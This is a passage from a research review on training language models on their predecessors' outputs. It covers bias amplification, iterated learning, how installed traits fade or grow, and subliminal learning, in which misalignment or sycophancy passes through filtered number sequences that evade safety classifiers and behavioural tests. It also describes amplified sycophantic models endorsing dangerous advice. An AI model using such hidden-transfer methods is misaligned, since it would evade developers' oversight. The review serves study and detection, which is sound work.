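Perplexity improved in every case, and the researchers present this as a sign that better language modelling can hide growing bias. But they computed perplexity on the data each model had just trained on, which changed from round to round. The drop in perplexity means that the biographies were becoming easier to predict, as one would expect if they were becoming more uniform. It does not show that the models were getting better at predicting human text, which the collapse experiments with real test sets measured.

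The continual results are also a poor example of bias appearing before collapse. In the seeded version, MMLU fell by ten points, more than half of the model's margin over guessing. In the few-shot version, the model ended up scoring no better than guessing, and its gender gap nearly returned to its starting value. Just as garbled replies can pass for safe ones, a model that has lost much of its ability may look fairer than it is.

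Restart training gives cleaner evidence, because the bias grew while general ability held. After one round on seeded synthetic biographies, the gap had widened from 13.2 to 17.5 points, while MMLU was unchanged at 42.2% and perplexity had barely moved. The gap then stopped growing, and was 17.4, 14.2, 18.3 and 17.9 over the next four rounds. In the few-shot version it grew for longer, from 16.4 in the first round to 19.7 in the fourth. The seeded pattern looks like a single increase when synthetic text replaces human text, with little sign that the bias compounds over later rounds.

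In a control reported only in an appendix, the researchers trained the model five times on the same human biographies. Its gap stayed between 11.3 and 13.2 points, so repeated training alone does not explain the widening. This strengthens the case against synthetic data. But the control's MMLU score fell to 34.6%, close to the seeded continual model's 33.8% after the same number of training rounds, when that model's gap was 20.4 points. Almost all of the seeded model's loss of general ability up to then can therefore be attributed to repeated training on a small, narrow collection rather than to synthetic text, which weakens the comparison with collapse.

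The accuracy gap is noisy, and the tables give one value per round with no estimate of the variation between runs. In the seeded restart version, the gap on nurses' biographies went from 8 points to 49 to 12 over three consecutive rounds. Changes were steadier under continual training. The model's advantage at recognising male attorneys over female ones, with "paralegal" as the alternative, rose from 20.5 points to 49. One of two outside tests of stereotyping showed bias doubling under seeded continual training. On the other, the model's preference for stereotyped sentences fluctuated and ended slightly lower.

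Every synthetic arm contains some human text, but none has an anchor in the ordinary sense. Thirty human tokens at the start of a short biography leave only about 52% of the seeded text synthetic, and those tokens probably often reveal the person's gender and field. The gap still widened. The researchers did not mix whole human biographies into each round, so the study can't show how far a steady human share would have narrowed the gap. The models also wrote at a temperature of 0.9. By the calculation above, that alone would favour the majority a little in each generation, which may account for part of the widening.

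### Whether models' values are already converging

Commercial models have learned from one another's text for several years, so if recursion narrows the range of opinion, some narrowing might already be visible. Zhang and colleagues also compared their 106 models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. They placed both in a space of ten basic values, such as security, tradition and self-direction. The models clustered tightly at the edge of the human range, and most were further from their closest national match than any two countries were from each other. About 92% of the distance came from a difference in average position, not in spread.

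The spread was also narrow, with 11 of 21 representative models varying less than the population of any country. That comparison somewhat overstates human diversity, because a country's spread is the variation between its citizens, while a model's is the variation between its own answers. A single citizen interviewed repeatedly would also vary less than a nation. The displacement and the clustering of different companies' models are more informative.

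Zhang and colleagues attribute the clustering to alignment, the training that makes models helpful and safe. Recursion would also pull models together, so comparing finished models with people cannot separate the two explanations. Comparing base models with fine-tuned ones can help. Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024), in *Quantifying Generative Media Bias with a Corpus of Real-world and Generated News*, had nine models write 56,700 articles from the descriptions of 2,100 human ones. The instruction-tuned models showed a consistent political bias and differed significantly from the base models. The shift that Gadhia and colleagues found in OLMo 3's stories also points to post-training.

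Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, trace convergence to an earlier stage of training. They asked four open models 100 open-ended questions, fifty times each, at successive stages of post-training. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the answers to a given question already read like paraphrases of one another. Preference training and reinforcement learning made them only slightly more alike.

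Next they fine-tuned a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors about other subjects, and asked it for metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. For four of the five, the model developed a clear favourite, although the fine-tuning data contained none of those subjects or images. Adding a single example of the favourite raised its frequency to between 48% and 92%. A single example of an implausible image, "Time is a sandwich", had no such effect, and the model still compared time to a river in 48% of cases. Five to seven copies were enough for the model to learn an implausible metaphor. Base models also converged when the prompt made them act like assistants.

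Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reveals and amplifies preferences already formed in pretraining, but rarely introduces new ones. They studied metaphors and open-ended answers, and political or moral views may not behave the same way. If they do, the neutral formula's central assumption fails from the start, because the model does not reproduce the variety in its data. In a preliminary analysis, how often an image appeared in the pretraining text did not by itself predict which image became the favourite, so adding more human text of the same kind might not help.

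A single round of fine-tuning was enough to produce this narrowing, so recursion isn't necessary for it. Recursion could still contribute, because base models form their preferences during pretraining, and earlier models have written a growing share of the web text they train on. Researchers could test this by giving identical fine-tuning to base models pretrained before and after AI text became common online, then comparing the range of views they express. A narrower range in the later models would be evidence that recursion contributes, if the pretraining recipes were otherwise similar.

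## Whether a trait fades, holds or grows when models train on their predecessors' outputs

If models copied the proportions in their data exactly, they would pass a trait on unchanged apart from sampling noise. Fortier and colleagues' metaphors suggest that models instead bring their own preferences to whatever they learn. Cognitive scientists worked out what such preferences do to a chain of learners long before anyone trained chains of language models, because people pass languages down a similar chain, with each child learning from speakers who learned the same way.

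### Chains that end at the prior

In iterated learning, the first learner sees some data, forms a hypothesis about what produced them, and uses it to produce new data. Each later learner does the same, seeing only the data the previous learner produced.

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analysed chains of learners who follow Bayes' rule. Before seeing any data *d*, such a learner gives each hypothesis *h* a prior probability, which expresses its biases. It then weighs each hypothesis by how well it predicts the data:

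$$P(h \mid d) \propto P(d \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Griffiths and Kalish proved that if each learner picks a hypothesis at random according to these updated probabilities, the chance that a learner holds a given hypothesis converges over the generations to its prior probability. This is true whatever data the first learner saw and however much data each learner passes on.

Copying errors gradually erase the first model's influence. Suppose every model is either flattering or blunt. A flattering model's successor is blunt 8% of the time, and a blunt model's successor is flattering 2% of the time. These rates balance when 20% of models are flattering, so the chance of flattery approaches 20% in every chain. If the first model flatters, the chance is still about 48% after ten generations and continues to fall. The first model would have a permanent effect only if chains could get stuck, for example if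 both kinds of model always reproduced themselves perfectly.

In restart training, the base model acts as the prior, because every generation begins with the same one. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) based their experiment in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* on this correspondence. They ran LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B through ten restarted generations of 50,000 passages each, and measured the correlation between similarity in sentence structure and similarity in meaning. In chains that began with ordinary text, the correlation peaked at 0.47 in generation 3 and fell to 0.31 by generation 10. In chains that began with artificial, perfectly regular sentences, it went from 0.52 to 0.33. The two sets thus ended with similar correlations despite very different starting texts. The theory predicts this convergence, but general degradation could also have caused it, and the measure concerns grammar rather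 than values.

### How fast an installed trait fades

The theorem gives the destination but not the speed. For that, suppose a base model's prior for how often its replies should show some trait, such as flattery, is a Beta(1, 9) distribution, which averages 10% and favours low rates. The model then learns from *n* replies, of which *k* show the trait. Reali and Griffiths (2009), in *The evolution of frequency distributions*, derive the learning rule for two words that compete to name the same object. With this prior, the same rule gives an average estimate of

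$$\frac{k+1}{n+10}$$

The prior therefore counts as ten extra replies, one of which shows the trait. If the previous model showed the trait at rate *x*, its successor's rate is on average

$$x' = 0.1 + \frac{n}{n+10}\,(x - 0.1)$$

With 100 replies per generation, the distance from 10% shrinks by a factor of 100/110 each time. With 1,000 replies the factor is 1,000/1,010. For a trait that starts at 50%, the average rates are:

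| Replies per generation | After 10 generations | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 46% | 34% | 25% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 48% | 46% |

These are averages, and individual chains keep fluctuating. In the long run, about one chain in thirteen would show the trait in more than a quarter of its replies at any given time.

The equation has the same form as the one for a steady human share, with 10/(*n* + 10) in place of *h*. A fixed base model limits drift as much as a 9% human share would when each generation learns from 100 replies, and as much as a 1% share would when each learns from 1,000. Each generation therefore passes on the trait more faithfully when it passes on more data. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) studies how to stop the prior from pulling a chain away from what the first learner knew, and longer training sessions are one way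 to do it. In this example, if the number of replies started at 100 and doubled every generation, the trait would level off at about 43%.

This pull affects good traits as well as bad ones. If the first model refuses 99% of harmful requests but the base model's prior averages a 10% refusal rate, the rate falls to 44% after ten generations trained on 100 replies each. Even with 1,000 replies, one generation nearly doubles the share of harmful requests the model doesn't refuse, from 1% to 1.9%. If developers restart from an assistant that already refuses reliably, the same pull helps preserve refusals.

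### When learners settle on their best guess

A learner may instead adopt whichever hypothesis is most probable. Griffiths and Kalish found that the outcome is then more complicated, because it depends on the prior and on how much information passes between generations. Ren, Guo and colleagues applied this version to language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* and proved that such a chain eventually settles on a single hypothesis at a peak of the prior. If a base model gives flattery a slightly higher probability than bluntness, a chain of learners that sample will end up flattering slightly more than half the time, while a chain of learners that choose the most probable hypothesis can end up always flattering. Taori and Hashimoto's photo tagger, which always chose the likelier label, similarly exaggerated the patterns in its data.

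Ren and colleagues first tested this without any training, by passing examples from one prompt to the next. Models including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku saw which combinations of five objects turned on a light, guessed the rule, and wrote new examples from that rule for the next round. The spread of probability over the possible rules shrank almost to nothing. To create a bias, the researchers named one object "screen" and added a sentence to the prompt about turning the screen off afterwards. This made models more inclined to conclude that the screen did not turn on the light, and the inclination grew from round to round. When the examples gave only weak evidence about the true rule, the models ended up nearly certain at five of the six strengths of bias tested.

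It is unclear which kind of learner a language model resembles. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) gives a method for telling whether a model decides randomly or deterministically, which matters because a chain reveals the prior only when choices are random. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) cautions that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners. The theory is most useful for predicting direction. Plain imitation should move a restarted chain towards the base model's leanings, and more slowly when each generation has more data.

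### Seven installed traits

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* tests this prediction. (An idempotent operation has no further effect when repeated.) A University of Chicago team installed seven traits by fine-tuning a model on a small set of examples, sometimes only two dozen. The traits were misalignment (reckless advice), sycophancy, hopelessness, misanthropy, superstitious faith in luck, mystical bliss, and pessimism about NVIDIA's share price. The fine-tuned "seed model" wrote the training data for the next model, which did the same for the one after that. The models came from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families and had 1 billion to 70 billion weights.

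To measure a trait, the researchers asked each model twelve ordinary questions whose answers could show it, such as how to relax or when to start a new project. GPT-4o-mini gave each answer separate scores from 1 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. A run counted as amplified if the trait score in the fourth generation or later was at least 15 points above the seed model's.

The experiments used two forms of imitation. In the first, a model answered requests for everyday advice, and its successor learned to reproduce the answers. In the second, a model continued neutral opening lines into free-form documents, as a small-scale stand-in for pretraining on web text. Each generation's training restarted from the initial model unless otherwise stated.

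Traits mostly faded or held steady. Results were erratic with small datasets. Faith in luck grew when the seed model learned from 24 examples and each generation wrote 30 or 40 answers, but with 26 seed examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth generation. Traits held up better with more data. Bliss stayed roughly constant when each generation wrote 250 or 1,000 answers, and with enough data it lasted at least 20 generations. This agrees with the Beta example, in which more data per generation slows the return to the prior. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) also reports that a trait faded slowly when it passed down ten restarted generations hidden in number sequences.

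The trait grew in 12 of the 270 document chains: five for bliss, five for NVIDIA pessimism and two for misalignment. In the clearest cases each generation wrote only 30 documents, and raising that to 50 made the trait hold or fade. With so few documents, the trait could grow a lot in a few chains by chance alone. If it appeared in half of all documents, its share in a sample of 30 would typically be off by about nine percentage points.

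The team then repeated the amplified runs on chat answers with new random seeds to see whether the growth would recur. The trait amplified in 43 of 170 repeats that reused the original seed model, 36 of them for hopelessness, but in only one of 170 when the team also retrained the seed model. The retrained seed models often lacked the trait in the first place. Installing hopelessness was so sensitive to the number of examples that going from 14 to 16 raised the seed model's score from 5 to 40. The repeats with retrained seed models therefore provide little evidence about what happens to a trait once it has taken hold.

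Imitation can reliably amplify a quirk if something pushes the same way in every generation. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, trace one such push to a setting in vLLM, a program for running language models. With a fixed random seed, every request in a batch receives the same random draws, and so does the next generation. Training makes the tokens favoured by those draws more probable, and the same draws then favour them by a larger margin. In StableLM-2-1.6B, a small model, the proportion of distinct four-word sequences fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations, even though each generation restarted from the base weights. When Liu and Han changed the seed every generation, the proportion stayed at 0.95. In each of four chains that reused a seed, a single phrase ended up in at least 99% of samples.

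### Preference training that builds on itself

Preference training can supply a push of that kind as part of its ordinary working. The Chicago team used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model directly on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected, without a separate reward model. For a preferred reply *y*⁺ and a rejected reply *y*⁻, it minimises

$$-\ln \sigma\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y^{+})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{+})} - \ln\frac{\pi(y^{-})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{-})}\right]\right)$$

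Here π is the model in training and π_ref is a fixed reference model. The function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training discourages departures from the reference. The loss falls as the preferred reply becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference.

In every generation, the preferred replies came from the previous model and the rejected ones from the initial model, to simulate users who always prefer the newest version. Each model therefore learned to be more like its predecessor and less like the original, and moved further in the same direction. No person or judge compared any replies, so the experiment leaves out a judge's effect on such a loop.

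Suppose each round of training doubles the odds that a reply shows the trait. Under continual training, a trait at 10% rises to 18% after one generation, 47% after three and 78% after five. Under restart training, every generation starts from the original 10% and the odds double only once, so the trait stays at 18%.

The results followed this pattern. Most of these experiments used Qwen3-4B, with 100 pairs in the first generation and 40 to 160 in each later one.

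| What the successor learned from | Starting weights | What happened to the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Chat answers | Initial model | Mostly faded or held; grew in isolated settings |
| Documents | Initial model | Grew in 12 of 270 runs |
| Documents | Predecessor | Did not grow |
| Preference pairs | Predecessor | Bliss grew strongly, luck in most settings, misanthropy moderately, misalignment barely |
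| Preference pairs | Initial model | Mostly did not grow |

The trait grew reliably only when models both trained on preference pairs and inherited their predecessor's weights. Continual training on documents produced no growth. When preference training restarted each generation, the trait grew only if the team combined a learning rate that was not reduced with an unusually large dataset, and it stopped growing after the second generation. The trait also grew when the rejected replies came from the model two generations back, even though early models barely differed in their trait scores.

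Part of the explanation is that the reference model in the continual runs was always the previous model, so the penalty limited the size of each step but not the total distance from the starting model. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) makes the same point about repeated DPO in general, where an error that one model picks up from noisy preferences passes into the next round's reference and can grow. Testing each model only against its predecessor likewise measures each step but not the total change.

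Misalignment barely grew, though. Bliss and luck, which affect the tone of almost any reply, grew the most. The researchers think misalignment might grow with more extreme settings or more data, but they did not show this.

### Whether incoherence limits amplification

In nearly all the runs where imitation amplified a trait, the writing got worse. The final models in the luck experiment scored close to the maximum for the trait, but their replies were mostly strings of emoji associated with good fortune. Models that became hopeless apologised over and over or repeated single tokens. The Chicago team therefore describes collapse as partial protection, because a trait strong enough to cause concern would also have ruined the model, and its developers would notice.

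This argument fits sycophancy poorly. The models amplified for sycophancy praised people for maxing out their credit cards, stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils, and never advised against any of these. Their replies fell into stock phrases but stayed fluent. Users would probably not regard such a model as broken, and many might prefer it.

Continual preference training is the larger exception. The judge's coherence scores stayed fairly high while bliss and luck grew, although sentences were much shorter by the fourth generation. The branching factor, which estimates how many next tokens a model treats as plausible on average, rose along with the trait. It fell sharply only in three runs with extreme settings, where coherence also dropped. A developer watching for the usual loss of variety would therefore have seen an apparent improvement.

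Sentence length is at least easy to monitor, and repeated DPO has had similar side effects in other work. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) applied up to six rounds of DPO to a model that translates another model's activations into text. Accuracy improved, mostly in the first few rounds, and different inputs still produced different outputs, but repetition within each output kept growing. The researchers used validation results to choose which round to keep instead of taking the last one.

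Even under imitation, it is doubtful that the trait caused the incoherence. The amplified runs used tiny datasets, which could produce both the chance jumps in a trait and the decline in writing. Models also become incoherent without any installed trait, as three of the eight models in *Break Step* did within three generations with independent random seeds. If incoherence stops traits from growing, methods that keep the text coherent could let traits grow more. Wang and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments offer only weak evidence that this happens.

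### What the experiments leave out

The Chicago team's datasets ran from a few dozen examples to about a thousand per generation, far below commercial scale. The team expected that ten or a hundred times more data would change little, but warned that this might not hold for pretraining. A character a model acquired from 24 examples may also be easier to lose than one a company built up over months of post-training. Commercial developers change the base model between generations, so a chain of models has no fixed prior to return to. A new base model may even have learned some of the trait from its predecessors' text on the web.

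No run mixed human text into the later generations, so the experiments do not show what effect such an anchor would have. The researchers suggest a different kind of anchor, which is to add rounds of supervised training on a fixed, curated dataset to the preference loop, but they did not test it.

If ten of every hundred training texts in the Beta example are human and none of them shows the trait, they pull its rate down while the prior pulls it towards 10%, and the rate settles at 5%. A harmful trait that starts at 50% then falls to 11% in ten generations, instead of the 25% it would reach without human text. Refusals that start at 99% fall to 18% instead of 44%. Human text that never contains a trait speeds its loss, whether or not the developer wanted to keep it.

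## Traits passed on through data that does not mention them

In the chains described so far, a trait reached the next model through text that displayed it, such as blissful advice or hopeless apologies. A developer could have found those examples and deleted them. In subliminal learning, the trait passes through data that seem unrelated to it, so deleting the examples that display it does not stop it from spreading.

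### Learning to love owls from numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues announced the effect in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026. In their main experiment, they used a system prompt, the instructions a model reads before a conversation, to tell a "teacher" model to love owls. They then had it continue sequences of random numbers and filtered out the 23% to 38% of replies that were not in the right format. They fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. The student never saw the instruction about owls, but it often named the owl when asked for its favourite animal.

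Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and asked each student 50 questions, 100 times each. The share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% before training to as much as 50.4% after training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher. Students of cat-loving teachers gave answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!", so they had picked up more than a single word. A love of dolphins did not transfer.

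Cloud and colleagues also passed traits, including misaligned behaviour, through computer code and written-out reasoning. Language models that inspected the numbers could not identify the teacher's favourite animal. The main restriction was that the teacher and student had to start from the same base model or from models that behaved almost alike.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this restriction. Suppose that teacher and student start from the same weights and training has moved the teacher a small distance from them. If the student takes one sufficiently small step towards imitating the teacher, on any data, the step cannot move the student away from the teacher, as measured by the loss the teacher was trained on.

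Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give the core of the argument in symbols. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. This change also shifts the outputs that the student will imitate, such as the probabilities of the next number, by about *J*Δ, where *J* is the matrix of derivatives of those outputs with respect to the weights. One training step of size η towards the teacher's outputs changes the student's weights by

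$$\delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \Delta$$

The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is then

$$\Delta^{\top}\delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A square cannot be negative, so the student moves partly in the teacher's direction or, at worst, at right angles to it. The inputs affect *J*, but the inequality holds for any inputs.

A model with two weights can illustrate how a trait passes from teacher to student. Suppose the trait depends only on the first weight, while the numbers the model generates depend on the sum of both. The teacher acquires the trait when its first weight rises by 1, which also raises the sum by 1. The student trains only to match the sum, and gradient descent raises each of its weights by 0.5. It now has half the trait, although nothing in its data concerned the trait. If the numbers had depended only on the second weight, the teacher's numbers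 would not have changed, and the student would have learned nothing.

The theorem covers only one small training step, while real training takes thousands. Zhang and Chen note that once the teacher has moved far from its starting point, many different weight changes can reproduce its outputs, and the student may learn one that lacks the trait. The outputs must also contain some trace of the trait. In one of their tests, a small image classifier learned to confuse trousers with sandals, and students then learned only from its outputs on handwritten digits. A fully connected student picked up about 41% of the confusion, but students with a convolutional design, which is more common for images, picked up almost none.

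Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the push lasts over a whole training run. Their teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits. The student was trained only to match three extra teacher outputs, which stood for no digit, on images of random noise. It still recognised 55% of real digits on average, where guessing gives 10%. On 78% of steps, the student's update pointed slightly towards better digit recognition, though its average cosine similarity with that direction was under 0.01. When Kitkana and Arora removed that component from each update, the student matched the teacher's outputs just as well but recognised only 10% of digits.

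*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar result, also for small image classifiers, by following the student's predictions instead of its weights. So the theory explains why a hidden trait *can* pass between related models, but its assumptions hold best in networks far simpler than a language model.

### What carries the trait in language models

Many of the experiments with open language models used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that reduces computation by freezing the model's weights and training a small add-on to them. The add-on's rank sets how many independent directions of change it can represent. Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is a by-product of this method. In their wolf experiment, wolves appeared in 1% of the student's answers at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. The best rank differed between animals,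 and the effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights.

The effect also depended on context. Nief and colleagues trained the student under Qwen's default system prompt, which begins by telling the model that it is Qwen. When they removed that prompt before asking about animals, the rate fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. Most of the effect depended on the word "Qwen". Most of the trait remained when the add-on was active only where the model read that word, and very little remained when the add-on was inactive only there.

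In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) also found no transfer under full fine-tuning in three open models, but they propose a mechanism for subliminal learning. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, like the persona vectors described earlier. Instructing the teacher to love cats shifts its activations in roughly one such direction, and training the student on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, the student acquired almost none of the trait. When they cancelled the matching shift in a trained student, more than half of the trait disappeared.

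This account explains why some traits fail to transfer. Across 16 animals, the better a vector worked when added directly to the original model, the more strongly the student learned the preference. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect, and students did not learn to love those animals. The account also explains why teacher and student usually have to be related. Adding a vector changes what a model says about cats, which the filter removes, but it also changes the model's numbers in ways specific to that model. Only a closely related student can learn the same vector from those numbers. Blank and colleagues consider the explanation incomplete because the vector did not reproduce the full effect.

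*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich et al., 2026) offers an explanation that does not require the teacher and student models to be related. It relies on log-linearity, the observation that a model's log-probability for a reply is approximately linear in certain features of the text. A system prompt gives some of these features more weight. Training a student on examples rich in those features should then shift it in the same direction as the prompt would, even if the examples never mention the prompt's subject.

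They turned this into a way of selecting pairs of replies from existing preference data. Let *s* be a system prompt that describes a trait and *x* a user's prompt, with *y*⁺ and *y*⁻ the preferred and rejected replies as before. Each pair gets the score

$$w = \ln\frac{p(y^{+}\mid x,s)}{p(y^{-}\mid x,s)} - \ln\frac{p(y^{+}\mid x)}{p(y^{-}\mid x)}$$

If the system prompt raises the odds of the preferred reply from 1:1 to 3:1, the pair scores ln 3, or about 1.1. Aden-Ali and colleagues keep the pairs with the highest scores, adjusted for length. The selected pairs appear unrelated to the trait, but a model trained on them with DPO acquires it.

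Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, applied the method to a real collection of preference data. They used OLMo-2-1B, a model with one billion weights, to score 740,000 pairs for either sycophancy or malice, and kept 25,000 each time. They then trained OLMo-2-1B and four unrelated models on each selection. All five became more sycophantic or more misaligned than after training on a random selection. Different companies' models may share features for ordinary language that they do not share for strings of digits, which would explain why Cloud and colleagues' attempts to pass traits between unrelated models mostly failed. However, the pairs were deliberately selected for one trait, so the result does not show that ordinary data pass traits between unrelated models.

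Hu and colleagues also found a reason to doubt that low-rank training fully explains the transfer. Two Llama models learned almost nothing from a teacher's numbers under the usual recipe. They did acquire the preference when the researchers added sixteen meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt, and also when they trained only the embedding matrix, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, without LoRA. The signal was therefore already in the data, and the training recipe determined whether the student learned it. A developer who sees no transfer under one recipe cannot assume there will be none under another.

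It is uncertain how much of this applies to commercial training. Cloud and colleagues observed reliable transfer in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models. Transfer through number sequences is less likely between GPT-6 Astra and its predecessors because Astra has a new base model. Transfer is more plausible within one model family, for example when developers fine-tune a base model on text that its own assistant version wrote.

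### Ten generations of numbers

All of these experiments stop after one student. Vo and colleagues ran the chain for ten generations, starting from Qwen2.5-7B. They fine-tuned each teacher on 90 short answers that all named the owl. The teacher then continued 30,000 number sequences, and a filter kept only replies made of digits, spaces and punctuation. Each later generation was a fresh copy of the original model trained with LoRA on its predecessor's filtered numbers, so only the teacher trained on text about owls.

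They asked each model twenty new questions that invited it to choose an animal, three times each, and counted the answers that mentioned an owl. The original model mentioned one in none of 300 answers, and the three teachers mentioned one in every answer. Across the three chains, the rate fell to 55.6% in generation 1 and 21.1% in generation 10. Most of the loss came in the first step, when the training data changed from owl text to numbers. After that, the rate fell by about 10% of its value per generation, and more slowly towards the end. If it kept falling by 10% per generation, it would take nearly thirty more generations to drop below 1%.

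Vo and colleagues also measured the trait inside the models. They took the average difference in activations between the teachers and the original model, and measured how far each student had moved in that direction. For each chain, they used the teachers from the other two chains so that the direction would not reflect quirks of the chain under test. In a late layer, generation 10 still showed 57.5% of its teachers' movement, although it named owls only about a fifth as often.

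The two measures came apart completely when the system prompt changed:

| System prompt during the test | Teachers' answers that mention owls | Generation 10's answers that mention owls | Generation 10's internal reading, relative to the default prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default, as in training | 100% | 21% | 100% |
| None | 80% | 0% | 30% |
| One that calls the model ChatGPT | 97% | 2% | 67% |

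With no system prompt, the generation 10 models never mentioned an owl in 180 answers, but the internal reading was positive on all twenty questions in all three chains.

A positive reading alone does not prove that a model has retained a love of owls, because a control direction with no owl content also gave positive readings. Vo and colleagues found stronger evidence in a steering test. They computed the average difference in activations between a generation 10 student and the original model, then added it to the original model's activations. The original model then mentioned owls in 21% of answers with the default prompt and 19% without it, though the students never mentioned owls without the prompt. The same procedure with students from two control chains produced no mentions of owls. The added vector had to be almost as large as the activations, so the test shows that the direction can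 produce the trait but does not show that it is active at ordinary strength.

The rates describe three selected chains. Vo and colleagues chose one random seed in advance and the other two because a large share of their teachers' replies passed the filter. Eight teachers trained with the same recipe all named owls every time, but the share of their replies that passed ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. The teacher with the lowest share produced only 444 usable sequences, and its chain did not transmit the trait. Separately, cutting a successful teacher's data to 444 sequences reduced its student's owl rate from 37% to 4%. As with openly expressed traits, the trait lasted longer when each generation had more data.

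Ten generations are too few to show whether the rate would reach zero or level off above it, and the theorem does not settle this either. Each student starts training from the same point as its predecessor, so the pull towards the predecessor should not reverse, but the theorem sets no minimum strength for that pull. Vo and colleagues also did not test a harmful trait, continual training or any mixture with human text.

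### What tests of text and behaviour miss

A developer who read the training data in the number experiments would find nothing wrong. The filter already removes every mention of owls, which is the obvious remedy for an openly expressed trait. The usual signs of collapse would not help much either. In one chain, the median perplexity of the students' answers, as scored by the original model, fell from 15.7 in generation 1 to 7.2 in generation 10. A developer might read that drop as cleaner text or a loss of variety, but not as evidence of a preference for an animal.

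A behavioural test can detect a trait only under conditions in which the trait appears. In Vo and colleagues' chains, a developer who tested generation 10 without a system prompt would have approved a model that still named owls in a fifth of its answers under the default system prompt. Asking more questions without the system prompt might not have helped, and raising the sampling temperature did not. Kaplan found the same problem with reasoning switched on and off. Companies that build products on a model often write their own system prompts, so no developer can test every setting.

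It is also unknown whether a model that never shows a trait in testing can pass it on. Vo and colleagues always had their student models write numbers under the default prompt, where the trait was still visible. They suggest continuing a chain after the trait disappears from behaviour.

### Reading data through a model

Training data that look harmless to a reader may still make a model misaligned. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on false answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sport, none with harmful content. The more strongly a model disbelieved the answers, the more misaligned it became on unrelated questions. With the mathematics data, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% to over 60% as the training answers became more wrong.

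They also trained models on single false facts, such as that Britain had voted to stay in the European Union. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, flagged at most 2.2% of any of these datasets, and GPT-4o, judging harm, flagged at most 1.2%. Both flagged at least 76% of openly dangerous medical and financial advice. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, by Balcells Obeso and colleagues (October 2026), also shows that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

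The original model's activations were more informative. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues ran each dataset of wrong answers through the model before fine-tuning it and measured its activations along eight persona vectors. Within every subject, datasets whose answers were more wrong produced higher readings for dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism. A developer could therefore have noticed a problem before fine-tuning, at least by comparing datasets on the same subject.

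The same readings predicted damage poorly, because the subjects started from such different levels that no single threshold separated safe from unsafe data. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also collected two sets of answers for each of twelve false facts, one from a model instructed to assert the falsehood and one from a model told a coherent story in which it was true. The first set made models more misaligned for eleven of the twelve facts, but the two sets gave similar readings on every vector. The vectors apparently detected falsehood, which a careful fact-checker could also have found, but number sequences contain no claims to check.

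Hu and colleagues' method, SALVE, searches for the system prompt under which the original model would have been most likely to write the data. In theory, the best answer is the prompt the teacher received, because any other prompt adds KL divergence to the average loss. In practice, SALVE first tunes a string of artificial tokens to fit the data, then asks the model to put that string into words, and keeps the wording that fits best. In 18 of 20 runs on number sequences, the recovered prompt named the right animal. Seven other search methods, including one in which GPT-5.4-mini proposed the prompts, never recovered a prompt that named it.

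SALVE recovered the animal even from data that failed to change the student, so it can flag a risk before anyone trains on the data. It was much less reliable when the teacher's preference came from a steering vector instead of a prompt. On the selected preference data, at least one run in three produced a prompt that clearly reflected the trait for almost all of the models, but other runs produced nothing useful. One prompt recovered from data chosen to induce sycophancy in a Llama model was only a film recommendation to a friend. For number sequences, SALVE also needs a model closely related to the teacher, which developers who collect text from the web often won't have.

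Hu and colleagues came closest to testing an anchor when they replaced part of the biased data with random numbers or with numbers from an unbiased teacher. The students' preference weakened as the biased share fell, and SALVE began to miss the animal at about the same point. Human text might dilute a hidden trait in the same way, but no one has yet tested this over several generations. Dilution also makes the trait harder to find, so a developer who relies on it may be left with a weak trait they cannot detect.

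## Loss of refusals while general ability holds

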